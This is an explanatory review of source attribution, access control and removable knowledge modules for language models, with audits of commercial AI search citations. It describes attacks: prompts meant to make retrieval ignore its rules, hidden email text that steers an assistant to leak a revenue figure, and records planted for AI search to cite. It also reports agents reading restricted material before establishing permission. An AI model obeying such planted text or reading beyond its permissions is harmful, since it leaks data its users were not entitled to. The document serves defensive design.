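∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how the loss on z changes as each weight changes. H describes how the loss curves around the final weights and corrects for that curvature. As an example that ignores H, suppose a model has two weights and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). A text with gradient (2, 1) scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 1, or 3, because training on it also made the answer more likely. A text with gradient (1, −1) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1), or 0.

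The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Even retraining without a text isn't a perfect standard, since random differences between training runs can change the result.

#### Stating a fact and teaching it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a version called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and its full training corpus of 160 billion tokens. They compressed the gradient of each of 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took 87 terabytes. At that rate, an index for OLMo's training text would need about 2,500 terabytes.

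TrackStar's top ten results included a passage that stated the fact for 51.5% of facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25, the word-matching formula that SILO also used. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.83 with BM25's. So the passages that best state a fact aren't necessarily those that most affect the model. For example, a text can make "English" a more likely answer to any question about language without mentioning the person the question is about. The extra training step is only an indirect test, though, because it measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may have learned the fact much earlier.

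#### A test with retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to the real test by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then training them again without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only a less common half. The full model had learned 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in another that the filtered model hadn't, so the removed sentences evidently mattered for those facts.

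The influence functions recovered them poorly. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences in one corpus and 26% in the other mentioned both halves. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These scores are slightly too low, since some of the sentences that mentioned only one half were also among those removed. The method did much better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top ten showed the pattern.

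The problem doesn't obviously go away in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

#### Cost and accuracy at larger scale

The software is improving quickly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran influence methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end graphics processors. They scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, about 260,000 tokens in total. The experiment shows that a large model fits on the hardware, but a full training corpus is millions of times longer.

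They also checked accuracy by repeating a short training run of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, leaving out one of 50 sequences each time. Their best method, which tracked the training steps as well as the final weights, ranked the effects of these removals with a correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Accurate attribution is therefore possible when the run is small and the developer has recorded it, but nobody has shown it for the whole training of a large commercial model.

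When a model states something without retrieving a record, the retrieval log contains no source for the statement. Influence functions can suggest which training texts the model learned it from, but they rank many texts that each changed the weights slightly, so an operator has no single record to correct.

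## Tests of access control in stores and in weights

Access control is meant to keep certain facts from certain users altogether, whereas an auditor can trace an answer to its source only after the model has given it. Before the model reads records from a knowledge store, the operator's permission filter removes those the user may not see. Restricting what the weights contain is much harder, but a training method published in July 2026 makes it possible for whole topics.

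### How a permission filter works

Search software ranks records by how well they match a question, and the best match may belong to somebody else. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They study systems shared by several tenants, meaning customers or departments that may not read each other's records. Their open-source system, OGX, works roughly like this:

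1. When someone adds a document, software cuts it into passages and labels each one with its owner and the groups that may read it.
2. When a user asks a question, the server confirms who the user is and looks up the user's groups.
3. The search selects passages that match the question and that the user may read.
4. The server puts those passages into the prompt, and the model answers.

The third step selects this set of records:

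$$R = \{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \tau \ \text{ and } \ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

D is the store, q the question, u the user, τ the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P the permission rule. Suppose an engineer asks about next year's budget. A confidential finance memo scores 0.92 and the engineering department's own spending plan scores 0.81. If τ is 0.7, both match, but P lets the engineer read only the plan, so only the plan enters the prompt. The model never receives the memo, so it can't reveal the memo however the engineer words the question.

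Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on three invented departments with 100 documents each. In 300 questions, a user from one department asked for another department's documents. Without the check, 98 to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage, as expected from a search that doesn't take the user's identity into account. With the check, none did. They also tried 90 prompts designed to make the system ignore its rules. These retrieved forbidden passages 62 to 80% of the time without the check and never with it, since the filter applies the same rule whatever the prompt contains. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

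The result depends on correct labels, a login system that identifies users correctly, and a check that runs on the operator's server. If the search runs on the user's machine, a modified copy of the software can skip the check, so complete mediation fails. Arceo and Narsing also state that their design doesn't cover what the model learned in training. They treat the model as untrusted and control only what goes into its prompt.

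### Where the check runs

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, 26 of which mainly measured access. It concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones, citing an experiment in which checks inside the database cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 test documents divided among 20 tenants. In one, application code searched for similar documents, looked up their details in a separate table and merged the results. In the other, a single database query did all of this. The experiment is weaker than it sounds because the 0.2% came from simulated bugs in the application's filter. It reflects how often the simulation made the filter fail, not a rate that anyone observed in a working company.

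The sample is also too small to distinguish the two rates. A rate of 0.2% means two leaks in 1,000 queries, and a system with that true rate would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 13.5% of the time (0.998 to the power of 1,000). The better argument for the database design is that it has fewer places where a check can fail. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print names the tenant in an ordinary search condition, which a programmer could forget to include. PostgreSQL, the database they used, can instead attach such a condition to a table as a fixed rule that applies to every query from an ordinary user account.

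#### Filtering after retrieval

Many systems fetch the best matches first and then remove those the user may not read. This can still keep the records secret if the removal happens before the model reads anything. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with this arrangement, but the system increasingly failed to find records that the user was allowed to see:

| Passages in the store | Share of the right passages found |
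|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

The software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, but in a large store nearly all of them belonged to other tenants, and the filter then removed those. The share of permitted passages falls in exact proportion as the store grows. This pattern probably results from the artificial test data, so real systems may lose less. A database that applies the permission rule during the search avoids the problem.

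Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Namboothiri in which fetching text before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing's result, probably because the two studies define exposure differently. Namboothiri studied systems with several agents, where a passage can reach another component before anyone checks it, while Arceo and Narsing counted the text that got through the finished filter.

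#### Filters that learn, and instructions to the model

Some filters use a trained model to decide whether a user should see a passage, for example from the user's role and the passage's content. ARBITER, a learned filter that Liu and colleagues discuss, was right on 85% of 389 queries. It scored 0.89 on F1, which combines the share of forbidden items a filter catches with the share of its refusals that are right. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another learned filter caught only 74% of the confidential queries when users didn't mention the project by name.

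These filters infer missing labels, so they can flag passages they shouldn't and miss ones they should flag. Such errors may be acceptable when deciding which passages to send to a human reviewer, but they make the filters a poor basis for guaranteeing that a user can't obtain a record.

Operators can also give an agent broad access and tell it to apply the rules itself. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on office tasks, including twelve in which they had to establish that they had permission before reading something. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, read the material before establishing permission in 13.9% of runs on those tasks. It never did so when its instructions included a general checklist. These results are very uncertain because there were so few tasks, and only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

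A good model can follow an access rule when reminded. But the agent still holds credentials that give it access to everything, and nothing stops it from reading restricted data if it misjudges a case or a document misleads it. If the database filters access, the same mistake only leads to a failed request.

### Missing and wrong labels

Every filter depends on its labels, and companies' records are often badly labelled. In Liu and colleagues' own test on 192 documents, filtering before retrieval worked when all the labels were present. When they removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled records as open to everyone, the model again copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases, roughly the share of labels removed.

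Refusing access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, would have hidden the unlabelled records instead, but it doesn't help when a label is wrong. If someone labels a redundancy plan "all staff", the filter will show it to all staff.

Some stores are graphs in which the software finds one record and follows its links to others. If it checks permissions only for the first record, a user could reach a restricted contract through an open project page. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot that repeats the check at every link. Liu and colleagues report that defences for such graphs remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted.

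Permission checks don't stop authorised users from extracting much of a store's contents through the model's answers. Few of the surveyed studies modelled this risk.

The published results probably make these defences look better than they are. In the survey, 96% of the access studies reported an improvement. Across all 118 studies, developers almost always tested their own defences, and 51 studies gave the attacker only one query.

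### Checking everyone who will see the answer

A filter normally checks the permissions of the person who asks, but that person may not be the only reader. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant can read anything in Alice's mailbox, including the revenue of a confidential project. An ordinary filter lets the assistant use that figure because Alice has the right to see it, even though the draft is going to Bob.

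Alice can read the draft first, but this may not protect her. Bob's email might contain hidden text that influences the assistant. In the paper's example, the draft proposes a meeting on May 7, from which Bob learns that the revenue was $7 million. Alice sees an ordinary suggestion for a date. Software that scans the draft for confidential figures would probably miss the leak too.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that the assistant use only records that every participant may read. If Sᵤ is the set of records open to user u, and U is everyone who will see the answer, the permitted set is:

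$$S_U = \bigcap_{u \in U} S_u$$

Suppose Alice may read 1,000 records and Bob may read 40, with 25 open to both. The assistant can use those 25 when it writes Alice's reply to Bob. If Charlie is copied in and may read only 10 of the 25, the assistant can use only those 10. For a shared document, the assistant has to check the permissions of everybody who can open it. If a useful record isn't open to every reader, the assistant can ask Alice for permission to use it, or leave it out if it sends mail without her review.

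Under this rule the assistant never reads the revenue record, so it doesn't have to recognise a hidden instruction or a disguised figure. The rule makes the assistant less useful as the number of readers grows, and it covers only the readers known at the time. Bob can forward the reply, or someone can share the document later. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule but didn't measure how often it would have prevented a leak or how much useful material it would have withheld.

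### Fine-tuning on restricted documents

Companies also fine-tune models on their own documents so that the models learn in-house terms and practices. Fine-tuning on restricted documents defeats the permission filter. If a company trains a model on its salary policy and gives all staff access to the model, an employee can get the policy from the weights, no matter which records the filter removes.

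Bhatt and colleagues propose that a user may use a fine-tuned model only if the user may read every document in its fine-tuning data. The choice of documents then determines who can use the model. Take four documents and three employees:

| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pricing rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Salary list | Yes | No | No |

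Only Alice may use a model trained on all four documents. Everybody may use a model trained on the handbook alone, but it contains little information. If only the salary list is left out, two users may use the model, which is trained on the other three documents. This gives six pairs of a document and a permitted reader, compared with four for the first model and three for the second.

A biclique is a set of users and documents in which every user may read every document. Finding the biclique with the most user-document pairs is computationally hard for a large company, so the researchers try each existing access list as a starting point. Microsoft uses an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that companies use to fine-tune models on their own data.

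The method's permission rule for a fine-tuned model is sensible but much coarser than a store's. If Charlie moves to another department and loses access to the pricing rules, an operator using a store can change the label on one record. A fine-tuned model has already learned the pricing rules, so the operator must either revoke Charlie's access to the whole model or train another one. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions to future work.

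### Permitted records that reveal a restricted fact

A filter can apply the right rule to every record and still let a secret out. Suppose a company plans to buy a competitor under the name Project Heron, and only the directors may know which one. The store has three records:

- A, open to all staff: "The Project Heron team will visit the competitor's head office in Tromsø on March 3."
- B, open to all staff: "Hallberg Marine is our only competitor based in Tromsø."
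- C, open to directors: "Project Heron is the purchase of Hallberg Marine."

An employee asks which company Project Heron concerns. The filter removes C and passes A and B, and the model answers "Hallberg Marine". The log shows two permitted reads and no violation. Checking everyone who will see the answer doesn't help either, because all staff may read both records.

In database security this is called the inference problem. The related aggregation problem arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. One entry in an intelligence agency's telephone directory may be harmless, but the complete directory reveals how the agency is organised. A language model makes both problems worse because it combines the information itself. A search engine would have returned the two documents among many others, and the employee would have had to notice the connection.

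The operator could also restrict A or B. This is similar to deleting one record from each revealing group, which protected secrets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. But the groups are hard to find, because a user who may read 1,000 records can combine them into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The operator could also use a retrieval log to track what each user has seen and refuse the record that would complete a revealing group, but two colleagues can each request one record and share what they learn.

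### GRAM and removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's weights can allow some access control, contrary to an assumption in the safety argument for a store. The company AE Studio developed the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM trains separate parts of a model on separate sensitive topics, so that an operator can switch a topic off for some users and leave it on for others.

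Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller one, a module, for each sensitive topic. The layer's output is:

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{in})$$

h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. With four topics, a vetted virology laboratory might get (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the general public (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

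Training determines which knowledge each part of the model stores. When the model trains on general text, the training program updates the core. When it trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next word, and the program always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core's weights as frozen during training on such topics, but in the main experiments they were frozen for only about half of the topic batches.

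Choosing this fraction involves a trade-off. In a test on children's stories, never updating the core on topic text gave the best separation but made the model worse at the topics it was supposed to keep. Always updating the core made the model better at those topics but left much more knowledge of the removed topics in it. During some general batches, the program also switches on a random module so that the core works well whichever modules are on.

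#### Measuring what a module removes

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They take an ordinary model trained on all the data and find the point in its training when it predicted a topic as well as the model under test. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached that level after 7,000, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the fully trained one.

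The smallest test of GRAM used 2 million children's stories and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a new model without the unwanted topics. LoRA starts from a filtered model and adds small removable sets of weights, called adapters, for those topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

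| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model behaved almost exactly like five separately trained models. In one story, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

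For the last column, the researchers trained each model briefly on the removed topics. This closed about half of the gap between "removed" and "kept" for both GRAM and data filtering. Even a model that never saw a topic can learn some of it quickly, so GRAM could hardly be expected to do better. For MaxEnt, the training closed almost the entire gap, which suggests that MaxEnt had hidden the topics without removing them.

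#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software.

GRAM again came close to data filtering on general text, kept topics and removed topics. The virology score was about 0.98 with that topic's module on. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM produced them all in one run that used the same computation as training an ordinary model. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and the virology score stayed at the same level with all four on. LoRA did about as well with one topic at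 a time but got worse when several adapters were on at once.

The scores for removed topics are far from zero, averaging about 0.7 in a version with 200 million weights. Most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary scientific English, which the core predicts well without any virology. When Roland and colleagues looked at single words, the loss rose mainly on specialised terms such as "latency" and "viral". This is the desired result, but they didn't test whether the model could answer questions about virology or help with a task. The core's web text probably also contains some basic virology, which would remain after a module was removed.

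#### Retraining on a removed topic

To test whether someone could restore the model's knowledge of a topic, the researchers trained the 800-million-weight model on 512 passages about it, roughly half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, and MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The passages amounted to 1.3% of the ordinary model's training data on the topic, so the test represents an attacker with little data. Roland and colleagues expect that much more data would restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

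They then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed similarly to data filtering at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on removed topics and recovered less after retraining. Anthropic says the protection is relatively harder and more expensive to bypass at larger scale.

Part of this trend comes from the design of the test. The retraining data stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so by the proportions given in the paper, it fell from about 22% of the original text on a topic for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might do considerably better. The ratio is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. As Roland and colleagues point out, the bigger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms, and an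 attacker cares about absolute ability. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each.

#### Missing labels in training

GRAM needs labels on its training text, much as a permission filter needs them on its records. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, the researchers removed half of the labels. Data filtering treated unlabelled text as general, so the model still learned the topics that filtering was meant to exclude and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with all modules on, and scored 0.60 after the researchers removed the modules. Once labelled papers have made a module specialise in virology, for example, unlabelled virology papers also seem to change mostly that module.

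This is an advantage over a store, where a missing label either exposes a record or hides it from everybody. But the researchers removed labels at random. In practice, the unlabelled documents are likely to be unusual ones that a classifier didn't recognise, and nobody has shown that the modules would absorb those as well.

GRAM is also not yet ready for use in a product. Roland and colleagues don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic hasn't applied the method to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Some topics may be impossible to separate. For example, an engineer who can find and repair security flaws already knows much of what an attacker needs.

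### Knowledge localisation and FlexOlmo

GRAM builds on knowledge localisation, a method Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025. Like GRAM, it directs training on a sensitive topic into a dedicated part of the weights, which can then be deleted. Anthropic says this work showed that such knowledge "can be confined to a removable slice of a model's weights". GRAM extends the method to several independent modules and was tested on larger models.

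FlexOlmo divides the weights by data owner instead of by topic. Each owner trains a block of weights, called an expert, on its own data without sharing it, and a shared model combines the experts. If an owner withdraws, its expert can be left out. This suits a publisher who wants to withdraw an archive, but leaving out one expert wouldn't remove virology from the model if several owners had contributed papers on it. The developers tested models with up to 37 billion weights, and adding the owners' experts to a public one improved results on 31 tasks by an average of 41%.

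### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, nearly 600 times as much text as in the GRAM tests. This was over ten times better than protections added after training, and the study found no damage to unrelated abilities. However, removing a topic from the weights doesn't stop a model from reading about it.

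But the models could use the missing information when the prompt contained it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and apply a text, which a reasoning core is supposed to have. A model with a search tool can therefore recover at least some of what filtering removed.

An operator who switches off a virology module for a user should therefore also keep the restricted virology records out of that user's searches.

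### Stores and modules compared

| | Store with a permission filter | Module in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit | One record | One topic, chosen before training |
| Reversing a decision | Change a label or restore a record | Flip a switch, but redrawing a topic means retraining |
| Readability | People can read each record | Nobody can list what a module contains |
| Someone who holds the weights | Doesn't get the store, but gets any residual knowledge | Gets the topic if the module is included |

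Each of the millions of records in Zhao and colleagues' store could have its own label. Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 modules, on children's stories, and separation weakened slightly as the number of modules grew. A module could keep a whole subject such as virology from the public, but modules are too coarse to keep one patient's diagnosis from a particular nurse.

Modules can also cover skills that don't fit into records, such as a virologist's judgement about which method will work. If training puts such a skill into a module, an operator can switch the skill off. The operator could also log which modules were on for each answer, but an auditor would learn only that the virology module was on, not which fact or skill the model had used.

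Neither method protects much against someone with a complete copy of the system. A thief who takes both the weights and the store can ignore the permission filter, and a thief who takes a GRAM model with all its modules can turn them on. A developer who publishes a model's weights can delete the sensitive modules first, so that anyone who wants the deleted knowledge has to retrain the model or supply the knowledge in the prompt. A company can likewise publish a core and keep its store private, but any sensitive knowledge left in the core is still exposed.

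## What source surveys and incident reports show about deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that researchers built or could inspect. The companies behind commercial assistants keep their retrieval logs private, so outsiders usually see only an answer and its citations. Researchers have still learned a good deal by asking these products thousands of questions and recording which sources they cite. Most of the products use the open web as their store, and anyone can add to it, so the results apply only partly to a private store that one company controls.

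### News answers checked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to run one of the largest checks of this kind. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and compared the claims with the cited sources.

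They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers, significant inaccuracy in 20%, and missing context in 14%. A sourcing problem could be a source that didn't contain the claim, an invented link, or no source at all. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer with two sources, neither of which contained many of the figures. SRF couldn't tell from outside where those figures came from. The operator's retrieval log would show whether ChatGPT had also received a page containing them but hadn't cited it. If there was no such page, the figures came from the model's weights, either as memorised facts or as guesses.

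In another case, Perplexity was asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. It listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in its answer. A log would show whether the model had received the other 16 pages, but only a test such as value substitution could show whether they had influenced the answer.

These figures describe products from mid-2025, and the companies have replaced the models since. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the BBC had moved from paid to free versions of several assistants. The raters worked for the broadcasters whose material they had asked the assistants to use, so they may have been stricter than other readers.

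A newer test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), found that the number of citations is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but answered 93.7% correctly.

### State-controlled media in answers

A survey of citations can also show whose material reaches users. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, looked for Russian state sources in chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. The study put 15 questions in each of five languages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that the study attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site linked to an intelligence agency.

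Such a citation appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions with a pro-Russian slant, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence to support a fixed pro-Russian view. Each percentage is based on 100 answers to only five different questions, so the exact figures could easily change with a different set of questions.

In one case, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The EU has banned RT, but a filter that blocks RT's own address wouldn't catch the copy. A company's private store can have the same weakness if an employee pastes a restricted document into an unrestricted one.

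Russian state sources may appear because someone planted them for chatbots to find, or because few other pages discuss the topic. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to tell whether large-scale planting is happening. The operator's log would help because it lists the other pages the search returned. If nearly all of them came from state outlets, the search found few alternatives. If they included Reuters reports that the model did not use, the problem is how the model selects sources.

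Evidence on other countries is mixed. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) combined ownership records for 9,761 news outlets with data on citations by seven AI systems. In one dataset, systems asked questions in a country's own language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Another dataset showed no such preference.

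Blocking these outlets at retrieval would not remove what the model learned from them in training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state-media articles in two large collections of web text for training language models. State media, including independent public broadcasters, made up 0.19% of the English pages collected in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. The share of English state-media pages from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of the rise came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers.

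Li and colleagues also tested retrieval directly, using questions about disputed territories. When they gave articles from one country's state media to a model, its answers moved towards that country's claims.

### Which sites AI search relies on

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to each of ten AI search products in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of citations from DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu. The other products fell in between.

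Some assistants heavily cited sites owned by the company that made them. Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other products. Citation counts can't explain this pattern. Baidu's search index may hold more of Baidu's pages, its ranking may favour them, or the model may cite them more readily than other pages in the results. A log of every candidate page and its rank would separate these explanations.

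Language models may have written many of the cited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged about 16% of them. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if a model wrote a page from its own weights, an auditor can follow the log to the page and read it, but can't trace its claims back to a source.

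### Pages retrieved but not cited

A few researchers have seen more than the citations. When someone uses ChatGPT in a browser, the website streams data to the browser that includes some of the searches and the pages they returned. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded this data for up to 80 questions, most of which they asked 20 times. These are the averages per answer:

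| Version | Searches | Main pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

The last column includes pages attached to a cited source, which the user may not see separately, so the gap between what the search returned and what the user sees is probably wider than the table shows. Someone who sees only the citations misses most of the pages, including any that contradicted the answer.

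A log needs to record the model's search queries as well as the user's question, because the two can differ. In this data, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, they searched only in English in more than two thirds of the runs. A user who asks in Chinese could therefore get an answer based mainly on English pages without knowing it.

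If nobody saved the list of pages a model retrieved when it answered, the list is probably lost. An auditor can't reconstruct it by asking the question again. Jiang and colleagues found that over 20 runs of the same question, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages, 44.5% of which appeared in only one run. They also tried to predict the model's citations from Google results and OpenAI's API, but the two together contained only 26.2% of the pages it cited.

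Data that a company chooses to disclose can be incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared disclosed searches with citations in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models had a median of 10 pages visited and 5 cited. OpenAI's GPT-4o models had a median of 2 for both, but this may not mean that they cited every page they visited, because 7% of their citations were to pages missing from the disclosed searches. This suggests that OpenAI had removed pages from the list before sharing it. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies disclose every retrieval step in a standard format, which existing monitoring software could record.

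Surveys that go through an API may also describe a different system from the one the public uses. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, ChatGPT cited 641 domains in English. GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers used through OpenAI's API, cited only 21 and searched the web in about half of its answers.

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected the largest recent sample, 158,099 answers to commercial questions with 468,037 citations, from June to September 2026. They also replayed the questions through the APIs to see which pages each search returned. Every page that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano cited had come from its own search, so a retrieval log would have covered all its citations. But 46% of the model's brand mentions had no supporting page, presumably because the model knew those brands from training. GPT-5.4 nano is one of OpenAI's smallest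 models, and a larger one might behave differently.

### Reading every record

Reviewing a store raises a different problem from auditing its use. An operator can open every record, but someone has to read them.

Zhao and colleagues' store has 54.6 million records. At ten seconds per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 76 years to read them all. The largest Co-LMLM store has 2.2 billion records, which would take over 3,000 years.

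Ten seconds is enough to read that Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769, but not to check it. If checking a record against a reliable source takes five minutes, checking the whole of the smaller store would take about 2,300 working years. Small stores are much quicker to read. At ten seconds each, one person can read 720,000 records a year, so a company with 100,000 records could have them all read in about seven weeks.

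For a large store, the obvious alternative is a random sample. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 records, which takes one long working day at ten seconds each, and find no fault. If a share p of all the records is faulty, the chance that 3,000 random records are all sound is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. The highest fault rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

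$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

A clean sample of 3,000 records therefore still allows a fault rate of about 0.1%, or some 55,000 faulty records in this store. To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would need a clean sample of about 1.6 million records, which would take one person more than two years to read. Both calculations assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 80%, the limit for the sample of 3,000 rises to about 68,000 faulty records.

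If the errors are ordinary ones, a store in which at least 99.9% of the records are right may be good enough. It is probably more accurate than most reference works, and an operator can correct the remaining errors as users report them.

### Planted records

Sampling is much less useful when someone has planted records on purpose, because a few may be enough to influence answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on the open web by publishing articles about a concept they had invented. Within a week, 8 of the 10 AI search products had cited one of the articles. In a separate comparison on little-discussed topics, over 20 posts on sites that a product rarely cited had less effect than one similar article on a site it often cited.

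Attackers can plant false information most easily about an invented concept, because no other page competes with the planted one. Once a product had begun citing the planted articles, 62.9% of its later answers about the invented concept cited them, compared with 18.8% for a widely discussed matter of opinion. A private store is harder to reach than the web, but many companies let employees add documents, and some stores take in emails and files from outside. An attacker who wants to change the bank details of one obscure supplier may need to plant only one record, because the store has few others about that supplier.

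If an attacker plants five records among the 54.6 million, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03% chance, or one in 3,600, of containing at least one of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewers would have to read 45% of the store, which would take one person 34 years.

Software can scan the whole store for planted records, but a false bank account number looks just like a real one. If the software also wrongly flags one record in a thousand, people have to check 54,600 harmless records, which takes about 150 hours at ten seconds each.

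An operator could start an audit with the most heavily used records, which the retrieval log identifies. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) surveyed 131,514 citations and found that half went to 547 of 23,399 sites. If use of a private store is similarly concentrated, reviewing a small part of it would cover much of what users read.

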